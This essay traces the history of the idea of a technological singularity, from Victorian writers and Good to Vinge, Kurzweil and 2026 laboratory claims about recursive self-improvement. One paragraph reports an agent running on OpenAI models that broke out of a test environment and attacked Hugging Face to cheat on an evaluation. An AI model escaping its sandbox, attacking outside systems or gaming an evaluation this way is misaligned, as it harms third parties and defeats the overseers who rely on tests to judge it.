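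Altman was thus making the acceleration claim, with a version of the explosion claim behind it, while playing down the horizon, since people living through the change would find each step ordinary. The comparison with a black hole is not very reassuring, though, because an observer who crosses a large black hole's horizon without noticing is torn apart soon afterwards. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

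In 2026 several company heads said that the event was close or had begun, though they did not mean the same thing by it:

- Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in January that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". In February, after AI agents had begun posting on a social network of their own, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that these were "just the very early stages".
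- Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, told an audience in May that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He explained to Semafor that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in". He told Axios that artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, could arrive within four years.
- Altman said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He had thought about superintelligence for so long, he added, that he was only now considering what came next.
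- Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

Musk's January statement is about irreversibility. Hassabis uses "singularity" for a historical period of very rapid change. At Stanford Graduate School of Business in 2026, he said artificial general intelligence would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. None of them says the future has become impossible to foresee, and several describe it in some detail.

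Such loose definitions make the statements hard to refute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that nobody knows what the word means and that Altman's essay never defines it. He also thinks chief executives make outlandish claims as part of the job. Musk's record supports him. In 2024, Musk predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

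Altman and Musk spoke in July just after an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself. It was pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson's test was stricter than Altman's, and neither Good nor Kurzweil would have required it, since an intelligence explosion could occur among machines that did exactly what people asked.

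### The laboratories return to self-improvement

People in the AI laboratories now mostly discuss the explosion claim, using Good's name for it, "intelligence explosion". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, considers AI that could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. This is close to what Good meant by "explosive" in 1962, and it does not suggest an infinity. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) used the phrase in an official research agenda, whose questions include how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion and who should have the power to slow one down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the phrase he meant AI systems suddenly improving at enormous speed.

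The more common term is "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. It spread widely after Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which defines it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic says that this has not happened and "is not inevitable", but presents evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. In a standard test, Claude has to make a program for training a small AI model run faster. The best version of Claude at the time made it about three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

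Claude was much weaker at deciding what to do. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude to suggest the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the first copy's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. On another 127 occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, it did so only about 20 per cent of the time.

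Some critics think the work people still do is the crucial part. A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that the process was not yet genuine self-improvement, because people still choose which code the AI should improve and have to check the results. Anthropic responds to this kind of objection that most progress in AI comes from trying many small changes, which Claude does well, and that judgement may be another skill AI acquires. It also accepts that the slowest step limits the whole process. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, the research would go only ten times as fast.

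OpenAI uses the term more loosely. Its RSI team has advertised for people to measure RSI's "current and future effects" on research, as if RSI had already started. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aimed to build an automated researcher by March 2028. It also admitted that it did not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that RSI seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI" and that the report didn't even spell out the abbreviation.

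Whether recursive self-improvement has begun therefore depends on the definition. Pachocki treats it as a matter of degree, with machines playing "a larger and larger role" in their own development, and by that definition it is well under way. Anthropic's definition sets a threshold that nobody has reached, though Clark puts the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. Neither definition requires the cycle to speed up. If each AI took a year to design its successor, the process would meet Anthropic's definition without causing an intelligence explosion.

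## Is it a religious expectation in technical language?

The singularity is only partly a religious expectation in technical language. The roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who wrote the most popular versions, promise an end to death and a transformed universe, and their versions closely resemble Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has little in common with those writings, and there is hardly any evidence that he or Vinge took the idea from religious authors. Even a proven religious origin would not show that the forecast is false.

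### Geraci's comparison

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, gave the fullest version of the religious account. He calls the beliefs that Moravec and Kurzweil popularised "Apocalyptic AI". An apocalypse, strictly speaking, is a text that reveals God's plans, such as the Book of Revelation. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: a sense of alienation in this world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies.

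Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, based the comparison mainly on four books: Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's books of 1999 and 2005. The last column of the table adds Good's 1965 paper, which Geraci did not include.

| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided world | Good against evil | The mind against the body that limits it | Absent |
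| Imminent transformation | God will soon intervene | Machines will soon surpass people | Machines will probably surpass people by 2000 |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds copied into machines | Absent |
| New realm | God's kingdom | Cyberspace, and then a universe that thinks | Absent |

Moravec complained that people learn slowly and then die, with a "wanton loss of knowledge and function". His remedy was uploading, or copying the pattern of a person's brain into a machine. He and Kurzweil also expected future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them so exactly that each copy would count as the original person.

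Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, find that Apocalyptic AI resembles Revelation even in the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus rules the earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates a New Jerusalem. In Apocalyptic AI, technology first makes a paradise on earth, and machines later replace biological life.

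As the table shows, Good shared only the expectation of a great change coming soon. Geraci and Robinson mention his and Ulam's "early claims" and count Vinge as a side contributor. Their thesis therefore explains the movement around Moravec and Kurzweil much better than it explains the origin of the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### How close is the resemblance?

The punishment of evil is central to the ancient story but missing from the modern one. In the apocalypses, good people suffer because of evil forces, and God punishes the guilty. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts, the problem is a body that wears out, and no one is judged or condemned.

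The wish to free the mind from the body could also have come from more than one source. Plato had it four centuries before Revelation was written, and the first Christians hoped for a better body rather than a life without one. People who had never heard of Plato or Christianity might want to live longer because they were afraid of dying.

A resemblance between the singularity and a religious idea is better evidence of descent when it is specific. Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) has both loose and specific examples. It compares the people who build a superior machine to God the creator and then, once they have left the universe to the machine, to a God who has withdrawn from the world. Comparisons this flexible would fit almost any story about powerful machines. But it also points out that personality does not survive from one life to the next in Hinduism and Buddhism, whereas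 Kurzweil wants to preserve the particular mind a person has now. This comparison is more specific because religious traditions differ on the point, and Kurzweil's choice is the one a Christian would make.

Geraci used Japan to test whether religion influences how people think about machines. The Japanese examples connect religion with machines but do not involve leaving the body behind. Shinto, the traditional Japanese religion, allows for sacred power in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their early robots, and in 1928 some Japanese prayed to a golden automaton Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate the emperor's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, though he doubted anyone could be sure they would ever be conscious.

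The comparison suggests that people could have arrived at a different version from Moravec's. But the Japanese examples are mostly about how people treat existing robots, while Moravec and Kurzweil were forecasting superhuman ones. A better test would compare Japanese forecasts with Western ones, and Geraci says the Japanese case needs much more data.

### Who read whom?

Two writers may say similar things because one read the other, because both read a third, or because they were thinking about the same problem. To show that the idea of the singularity came from religion, a historian needs a citation, a borrowed name or some other evidence that its proponents had read religious writing.

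Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest", wrote of the need for a new religion, and said that evolution moves towards our conception of God without ever reaching it. This religious language shows what the forecasts meant to him, but not that he got them from religion. He calculated his dates from the falling price of computing.

The best candidate for a religious source is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard believed matter evolves towards greater complexity and consciousness. He thought a layer of shared thought, the "noosphere", was forming around the earth, and that evolution would end in a union with God that he called the Omega Point.

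Some of Teilhard's writing sounds modern. Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, quotes his view that electronic computers would revolutionise research by increasing the "speed of thought". Teilhard described machines "accelerating and multiplying their own growth" in a network around the earth. He also expected humanity to reach a "critical point", which he connected with the return of Christ.

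Steinhart says Teilhard was almost certainly the first to discuss technology accelerating to a kind of singularity in which human intelligence becomes superintelligence. That claim depends on the exact combination of ideas, because some of them appeared long before Teilhard's main books came out. In 1909 Henry Adams predicted that thought would accelerate toward a limit, and in 1932 Campbell wrote about machines that designed better machines.

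The likeness between Teilhard and Kurzweil is also partly Steinhart's own work. He openly rewrites Teilhard in modern terms, replacing "consciousness" with "computation", and sorts Teilhard's history of the universe into Kurzweil's six epochs. The two men disagree on one important point, since Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through the universe by reorganising matter, while Teilhard thought expansion through space was a dead end. The theologian Ilia Delio, quoted by the P2P Foundation, raised another objection in 2012, writing that Teilhard did not want to transcend biology through technology but "to deepen the whole biological process of life".

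Steinhart proposes that Teilhard influenced the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who in turn influenced Moravec. The first link is secure, because Barrow and Tipler published their own Omega Point theory in a 1986 book and kept Teilhard's name for it. The link to Moravec is weaker. He may have taken other ideas from them, such as the simulation of the dead, but he had already published on his main idea, uploading, in the magazine *Analog* in 1978. Steinhart adds that many later writers use Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from. That may be true, but it is very hard to check, because writers can't cite a source they don't know.

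Russian cosmism is a similar case with even less evidence. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to raise all its ancestors from the dead and settle them on other worlds. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky studied as a young man in the library where Fedorov worked, so Fedorov may plausibly have influenced Russian ideas about space travel.

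Fedorov's plan closely resembles Moravec's resurrection of the dead, but it involves no artificial minds. No book-length English selection of Fedorov's work appeared until 1990, two years after *Mind Children*. In 2005 the AI researcher Hugo de Garis gave a book about godlike machines the subtitle *Cosmists vs. Terrans*. The shared word doesn't show that he had read Fedorov, since anyone might derive "cosmist" from "cosmos".

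The idea of an intelligence explosion itself seems to have come from outside religion, judging by what its early proponents are known to have read. Turing referred to Butler, who was arguing from Darwin, and Good worked with Turing. The 1847 passage on calculating machines appeared in a religious magazine, but it was a complaint about schooling. Vinge ended his 1993 paper with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has grown beyond our comprehension, but he had already been working on the idea for years and traced it to his trouble writing a story.

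### Löwith and Blumenberg

Historians had debated this kind of ancestry long before anyone applied it to computers. The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the whole modern belief in progress, including Condorcet's, is Christian hope in secular form. In *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, he wrote that the Greeks expected the future to follow the same pattern as the past. After destroying Carthage, the Roman general Scipio reflected that Rome would one day meet the same fate. Jews and Christians, by contrast, thought history was heading for a final goal. In the eighteenth century Voltaire replaced God's will with human reason, but he and his successors kept the idea of a final goal. Löwith concluded that, whatever we call ourselves, "we are still Jews and Christians" in our view of history.

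His main opponent, Blumenberg (1983), asked in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* what it would take to prove this. He compared the claim to an accusation that somebody has seized church property. The accuser has to identify the property and show that the church rightfully owned it and that somebody else took it. Blumenberg thought scholars had grown careless about meeting this burden of proof, and collected examples such as the claim that university examinations are a secular Last Judgment. He agreed that much in the modern age would be unthinkable without Christianity, but that is a much weaker claim than saying a particular modern idea is a Christian one in disguise.

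He also pointed out that in Christian teaching the end breaks into history from outside, while progress comes from within, as people carry on with what they are already doing. He suggested that the idea of progress came instead from sciences such as astronomy, where observations made over long periods gave more accurate results and so showed that knowledge could grow across generations. By the time the idea appeared, he argued, people felt more dread than hope about the Last Judgment, so the Judgment was an unlikely source of optimism.

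By Blumenberg's structural test, Kurzweil's singularity is a form of progress. Vinge's is harder to place because it is an abrupt break, but people still bring it about by building machines. The point about dread is less useful here, since writers on the singularity express plenty of both hope and dread.

Blumenberg had an explanation for why modern theories of history look so religious. According to his translator, Robert Wallace, Christianity had accustomed Europeans to an account of all history from the creation to the end. When thinkers gave up that account, they still felt obliged to explain history as a whole, so they stretched the modest idea that knowledge can improve into a law of inevitable progress. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation" because a new idea fills the position an old one left empty.

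This explanation fits Kurzweil better than Löwith's theory does. Kurzweil took an observation about engineering, the falling price of computing, and turned it into a law that starts with the beginning of the universe and ends with the universe waking up. The price data don't require a story on that scale. A historian can accept this explanation without finding a religious book that Kurzweil copied.

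### Does the ancestry matter?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later accepted that the universe had expanded from a hot, dense state because they found radiation left over from that state.

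Tipler's Omega Point fared worse. He and Barrow needed the universe to collapse in a "Big Crunch" to provide enough energy for unlimited computation. Astronomers have since found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which Steinhart concedes appears to refute the theory. In both cases, measurements settled the question regardless of the religious connection.

Good's argument can likewise be judged on its merits. Walsh and Hanson object to steps in it, and their objections would be just as strong if Good's motives had been religious. Whether Vinge was right about the several routes to superhuman minds is also a question about technology.

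Geraci doesn't commit the fallacy. He thinks the public should be able to debate the religious content of these books "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". He does doubt the predictions, but his reason, given in *Engineering Prophecies*, is that prophetic books "don't have much track record at producing apocalyptic outcomes".

That is a fairer objection, because it concerns evidence. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, which calls the singularity "the rapture for nerds", makes the same case from the record of AI forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 his colleague Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI in three to eight years. Both were badly wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates. But the article also argues that researchers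 were only building better specialised systems, which is no longer true, because by 2026 the same general models write software, prove theorems and hold conversations.

The source of a belief does matter when people cite the number of believers as evidence. If many engineers expect a singularity because they find it comforting, their agreement adds nothing to the arguments. The same is true of people who dismiss it because they don't want humans to lose their place as the most intelligent beings on earth.

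### What the religious reading explains

The religious interpretation explains best why the popular versions contain so much that is unnecessary to the argument. Good's reasoning doesn't imply that anyone will live forever. Machines could design better machines for a century without anybody uploading a mind or simulating a dead relative. Moravec and Kurzweil combined these ideas with superintelligence, and the combination makes more sense as an answer to old hopes about death than as a forecast about computer design. Geraci admits that nobody could have predicted uploading by studying ancient Christianity, but he claims that the desire for it grew out of that tradition.

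The religious reading may also help explain the idea's popularity, though the evidence is weaker. In a survey that Geraci promoted through robotics websites, 30 per cent of the enthusiasts who responded had read at least one book of this kind. When Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA campus in California, more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate programme. These figures show wide interest, but not that religion was the reason for it. Geraci also visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, and many people there told him they had never discussed these claims before, which suggests that their work did not depend on them.

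Some of the religious language may simply reflect how powerful the imagined machines are. Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, argues that people readily see divinity in anything impressive enough, including things they have made. In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect all the computers of 96 billion planets and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies, "Yes, now there is a God," and one of the engineers leaps for the switch. Readers can find this frightening without knowing anything about Revelation.

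Novelists have also shown that one can imagine Moravec's technology without his paradise. Charles Stross wrote about selfish machines that use uploaded human minds as currency, and Cory Doctorow put uploading at the centre of a murder mystery set in a Disney park.

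## Did the idea have to wait for the computer?

Most of the idea of a singularity came before the computer. By 1940, writers had already imagined machines that surpassed people, machines that designed their successors, history speeding towards a limit, and a future nobody could picture. But none of them is known to have explained why each round of machine design should come sooner than the last. That explanation came from people who worked with computers. Computers also gave them better reasons to expect a singularity, and a trend they could use to estimate when it would happen.

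### The argument for waiting

Few writers say outright that the idea was unthinkable before the computer. More often they start its history in the 1940s or 1950s. Taylor and Dorin criticise this habit, but there is a good argument for it, which begins with an objection by René Descartes.

Descartes wrote in 1637 that reason is a universal instrument, useful in every situation, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does. He thought no machine could have enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life. If he was right, even a clever machine can do only the specific things its parts are arranged to do, and there is no reason to expect it to design anything new.

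Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers answered the part of this objection about machinery. Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. He then proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of all the others without any change to its parts. The user writes a description of another machine on the tape, followed by that machine's input, and the universal machine simulates it step by step.

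The description of M is a string of symbols, which a machine can change. A program can therefore take another program as its input and produce a better version of it. The same program can also do its thinking in less time on faster hardware, so engineers can measure and increase the speed of machine thought. Butler could not have said any of this about steam engines. On this view, he and the other early writers imagined a superior machine but had no account of how it might improve itself.

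Turing's proof shows that one machine can carry out any procedure that another such machine can. However, the argument also assumes that thinking is such a procedure, which the proof does not show. The proof would not have changed Descartes's belief that reason belonged to an immaterial soul. People needed a natural account of the mind before the computer could make any difference to the question.

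### Programmable machines without the idea

The idea did not appear as soon as somebody designed a programmable machine. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage planned an "Analytical Engine" that would take its instructions from punched cards, and its next step would depend on its earlier results. He never built it. Ada Lovelace, who published notes on the design in 1843, understood programmable machinery better than almost anyone alive. She thought the engine might compose elaborate music, but she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and concluded that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

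In a book of 1837, Babbage described a calculating engine that displays 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 100,000,001. An observer would be certain that the next number was 100,000,002, but the engine displays 100,010,002, because its maker had set it from the start to change its rule at that point. The example shows how extrapolation can fail without warning, though Babbage used it to defend miracles, arguing that God could have arranged the exceptions to natural law in advance.

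The magazine passage about machines curing their own faults appeared in 1847, four years after Lovelace's notes. A crank-driven calculator that could not follow a program prompted it. The idea of a self-improving machine therefore didn't require a design for a programmable one, and such a design was not enough to produce the idea.

Fowler Wright and Campbell wrote about machines that design machines in 1929 and 1932, before Turing's paper. Their stories weaken the objection that Babbage's engine was meant to work on numbers, not on its own instructions, and that only a machine able to rewrite programs would have suggested the idea. This kind of story also changed little once computers existed. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), as Taylor and Dorin summarise it, killer robots become too dangerous for their makers to approach, reproduce by themselves and start to design new kinds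 of robot. Fowler Wright's machines had done much the same 24 years earlier.

Writers tended to imagine the superior machine as a larger version of whatever technology impressed people at the time. In 1802 the theologian William Paley asked readers to suppose that a watch could produce other watches. By the 1840s, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, this seemed less far-fetched, and the narrator of *Coningsby* (1844), a novel by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, called machines that make machines "the mystery of mysteries". Moynihan's *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* adds examples based on communication. In 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp printed a cross-section of a telegraph cable beside one of a nerve. In Lionel Britton's play *Brain*, staged in London in 1930, humanity builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara that eventually does all the world's thinking.

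Moynihan credits Britton with an insight that later helped to found artificial intelligence research: cleverness is something a system does, and the system need not be made of flesh. This is evidence that people could hold this view of the mind without having seen a computer. But the brain Britton imagined does not design a successor, and it ends up drifting through space until it hits a star.

### What else had to come first

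Historians of ideas offer a third answer, that the idea had to wait for changes in thought that came before the computer. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck described one of these changes in *Futures Past* (1979). He argued that until about the middle of the eighteenth century, most Europeans expected life in this world to go on much as it always had, so statesmen could learn from past examples. People then began to expect things that had never happened before, and to feel that events were speeding up. In 1793 Robespierre told the deputies of the French Convention that the progress of reason had prepared the Revolution and that they had a duty to hasten it.

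Koselleck called what people have already lived through their "space of experience" and what they look forward to their "horizon of expectation". He illustrated the second phrase with a Soviet joke. Khrushchev announces that communism is already on the horizon, and a listener looks the word up and finds that a horizon is a line that recedes as you approach it. Vinge's horizon is different, because people are supposed to reach it on a particular date. But the claim that nobody can foresee the future does seem to depend on the change Koselleck described. It would be an odd claim to make if you expected the future to resemble the past.

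*How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) makes a similar argument about the idea of human extinction. Ancient philosophers wrote about worlds being destroyed, but they thought that whatever nature lost would eventually return. Aristotle held that everything useful had already been discovered, which left little room for unprecedented dangers. By Moynihan's account, the idea of permanent extinction needed several developments. Medieval Islamic and Christian thinkers learned to discuss whatever was logically possible, even if nobody had experienced it. Mathematicians worked out how to calculate probabilities, and by 1800 the naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species.

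Moynihan concludes that the idea of human extinction "did not, and could not, exist until a few centuries ago". The evidence supports "did not" better than "could not", because it is much harder to show that nobody could have thought of an idea than to show that nobody wrote it down. The same caution applies to the claim that the singularity was unthinkable before 1940.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford's Innovative Work*, suggests two further conditions for the idea: a belief that evolution might continue past humanity, and attempts to measure intelligence. Europeans had long ranked people above animals and below angels, and nobody expected one rank to turn into another. After Darwin, the public came to think evolution might lead to something "more than human without being supernatural". Francis Galton then tried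 to measure mental ability, and by 1905 Alfred Binet had a questionnaire for children that led to IQ tests. J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder*, which Chiang says is generally considered the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence, followed in 1911. Its genius, a boy with an enormous head, dies before he can do much.

This explains why later writers could treat intelligence as a quantity that might rise above the human level. Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine depends, at least loosely, on such a scale. But Darwin can't have been strictly necessary, because the 1847 passage described a machine with ideas beyond the human mind twelve years before the *Origin*.

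Darwin's theory may even have delayed part of the explosion claim. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, points out that Butler's machines improve by a process like natural selection, which most recent versions of the singularity leave out. Marshall's learning machine and the descendants of von Neumann's automata improve in the same way. Natural selection explains how things can improve without a designer, so writers who relied on it did not need to suppose that a machine would design its successor. Wright and Campbell came closer to the explosion claim by imagining machines that did the work of engineers.

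### Two ways to misread an old text

Anyone who looks for early versions of an idea will find some. The French historian of science Georges Canguilhem, in *A Vital Rationalist*, borrowed the phrase "the precursor virus" for this habit. A precursor is supposed to have travelled part of a path that someone else later finished, and Canguilhem objected that nobody can say this without first showing that it was the same path. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in antiquity that the earth goes round the sun, and Copernicus cited him, but Canguilhem considered their projects different because Copernicus was building a complete mathematical system.

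Canguilhem also showed what people gain from finding precursors. In 1858 a professor at Olmütz declared that the whole theory of reflex movement was already in the work of George Prochaska, whom he claimed for the Czech fatherland. The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond replied that Descartes had described reflexes a century and a half before Prochaska. By giving Prochaska a precursor too, du Bois-Reymond protected the reputation of his own teacher, Johannes Müller.

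Lists of early singularity thinkers can also serve a purpose. Eden hoped to make people more aware of the idea's "deep roots" in traditional philosophy when critics were dismissing it as a cult. Stephens calls Hegel the clearest philosophical antecedent because Hegel thought history was rising towards absolute knowledge. But in that state mind understands itself completely, which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's horizon. Stephens also gives Henry Adams's prediction as 2025, though Adams offered that date only as an alternative to 1921.

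The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce is on several of these lists. Stephens includes him because he thought the universe was evolving from chaos towards pure mind, but Peirce put the end of that process in the infinitely distant future. Lara and colleagues include him because he asked, in an 1887 article on logical machines, how much thinking a machine could do. The lists leave out his answer, which was that a machine has no originality and cannot find its own problems.

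The English historian Quentin Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, called one version of this mistake the "mythology of doctrines". Historians start with a fully developed doctrine, expect every major writer to have had a view on it, and piece that view together from scattered remarks. They then praise the medieval writer Marsilius of Padua for his "remarkable anticipation" of Machiavelli, or criticize earlier writers for failing to reach an idea they were never looking for. Anthony Galluzzo, in *The Singularity in the 1790s*, applies the word "singularity" to the period of Godwin and Malthus, neither of whom could have known its later meaning.

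According to the abstract of Skinner's *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, we can't describe what people did in terms they could not have understood. By that test, we can't say that Condorcet forecast a technological singularity, because he would not have understood the claim. He would have understood, and probably accepted, the claim that he thought knowledge speeds up its own growth. Similarly, Campbell could hardly have denied that he had written about machines designing better machines.

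The opposite mistake is to deny that people had an idea because they lacked the later word for it. Canguilhem credits Gregor Mendel with an unprecedented concept, the independent hereditary character, which Mendel published in 1866, although the word "gene" dates from 1909. If the word "singularity" were essential, this history would have to exclude Good too, since he called the runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

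Canguilhem's own standard is so strict that it risks a similar mistake. He wanted proof that two thinkers had asked the same questions, for the same reasons, with the same concepts. Good started from the automation of science and Vinge from a story he couldn't write, so by this standard they did not share an idea either. A more practical approach is to ask which claims each text makes, though this still takes judgement. *The Mythologies of Contextualism*, an article on Skinner's method, argues that he tried and failed to replace the interpreter's judgement with a reliable procedure.

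### The authors compared

The table shows which of the three claims appear in the main authors' works, with the explosion claim divided into its steps. "Partly" means that something close to the claim appears. A dash means only that nobody has shown that the claim appears in those works.

| Author | Acceleration | Made mind surpasses maker | It designs its successor | The cycle speeds up | Horizon |
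|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet, 1795 | partly | — | — | — | partly |
| *Primitive Expounder*, 1847 | — | yes | partly | — | partly |
| Butler, 1863–72 | partly | yes | — | — | — |
| Marshall, about 1867 | — | yes | — | — | — |
| Adams, 1909 | yes | — | — | — | yes |
| Wright, 1929 | partly | yes | yes | — | yes |
| Stapledon, 1930 | — | yes | yes | — | — |
| Campbell, 1932 | — | yes | yes | partly | — |
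| Von Neumann and Ulam, 1948–58 | yes | — | partly | — | partly |
| Turing, 1951 | — | yes | — | — | partly |
| Good, 1959–65 | — | yes | yes | asserted | — |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | yes | partly | partly | yes, with a reason | — |
| Vinge, 1983–93 | yes | yes | yes | asserted | yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. Butler gets a "partly" for acceleration because he said that machines had advanced much faster than animals, but not that their progress was speeding up. Turing gets a "partly" for the horizon because he expected people to be kept busy "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". Solomonoff's entry is debatable because his machines need only match human scientists and outnumber them.

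Skinner would probably dislike the whole table, because it measures every author against a doctrine that only the last one held. It would certainly be a mistake to read the rows as scores, because Butler wasn't attempting Vinge's argument. The columns are more useful, since they show when each claim was available.

By 1932, writers had clearly stated every part of the idea but one. Adams had made the acceleration and horizon claims in 1909, several writers had described minds that surpass their makers, and Wright, Stapledon and Campbell had described such minds designing their successors. The exception was the claim that this cycle of design speeds up. Campbell may have described it, Good asserted it in 1959, and Solomonoff gave a reason for it in 1985.

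### What computing added

The early entries show that the parts of the idea were conceivable before computers. The missing step didn't strictly need a computer either. Hyperbolic growth was ordinary mathematics by Butler's time, and von Foerster later applied it to human population growth. A Victorian could have supposed that better machines would design still better ones in less time, and written down the equation.

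The Victorian would have had trouble explaining how this could happen, because somebody has to build each machine. Suppose the first machine needs two years to design a better one, each new machine designs twice as fast as the last, and every machine takes six months to build. Ten rounds then take about nine years. In the tenth round, the design takes only a day and a half, but the machine still takes six months to build, so no later round can take less than six months.

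If the successor is a program, it can be copied instead of built. With a minute for each copy, the same ten rounds take just under four years, and the last takes about a day and a half. Wright and Campbell lacked this mechanism, which depends on a program being a string of symbols. Copying does not avoid manufacturing delays entirely, since training a large neural network can still take months and new chips have to come from a factory. Solomonoff's version also relies on hardware, but the computer is still essential to it, because cheaper hardware makes it possible to run more copies of the same artificial scientist.

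Computing also made the idea more plausible. Lovelace could reasonably doubt that a machine would ever originate anything, because no machine had. After the war, people could watch programs play games, prove theorems and learn from examples, and disagreement shifted from whether machines could do any of this to how far they could go. Wright and Campbell needed only to tell an engaging story, but Good had to persuade an audience at IBM, whose business was making such machines.

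Adams already had a measurable trend before the computer, in the power that society drew from coal. By von Neumann's figures, computing capacity doubled about ten times as fast. It was also a more relevant measure, because a forecaster could compare computing power with estimates for the brain, as Moravec did, and calculate when a machine would think, which was impossible with coal.

The predicted date made the idea urgent. Butler and Wright had also warned readers, but Butler was at least half joking and Wright set his story in the far future. By the 1960s Good was telling readers to expect the machine within their lifetimes, and asking what its builders should do about it.

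Computers also changed the kind of superior mind people imagined. According to Chiang, machines have largely replaced superhuman people in science fiction since Vinge's 1993 paper, though improving the human brain biologically was still one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. A program can be copied, so unlike a brain, it need not die with one body. Earlier stories about superior minds had needed no computer. Beresford's novel was one, and another was Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931), in which a scientist speeds up his own evolution until his body withers and his brain swells.

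### Why "late twentieth century" is half right

Most parts of the singularity idea were in print 50 to 150 years before the late twentieth century, the period to which people often date it. That date is accurate for the name, which comes from Vinge's 1983 column, and for Solomonoff's reason for the speed-up. It is also accurate for the synthesis, since Vinge's row is the only complete one, and he explicitly joined the explosion claim to the horizon claim in 1993.

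This verdict could change if someone found new evidence in an old magazine, most importantly a text from before 1940 in which machines design better machines and each round comes sooner because the designers have improved. That would show that even the last step did not need a computer. Such a text would most likely appear in a non-English magazine, but a similar passage in Campbell's own stories would be equally good evidence.

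Evidence could also link the idea more closely to calculating machines. Campbell was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until 1931, while engineers there were building the differential analyser, a room-sized machine that solved equations with rotating shafts. If a letter showed that the analyser gave him the idea for "The Last Evolution", calculating machinery would have prompted two of the most important early texts, his and the one of 1847. Neither the analyser nor the crank-driven calculator could rewrite its own instructions, so the universal machine would still not have been necessary. But it would be harder to argue that the idea developed independently of calculating machines.

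## Can people today say what lies beyond a singularity?

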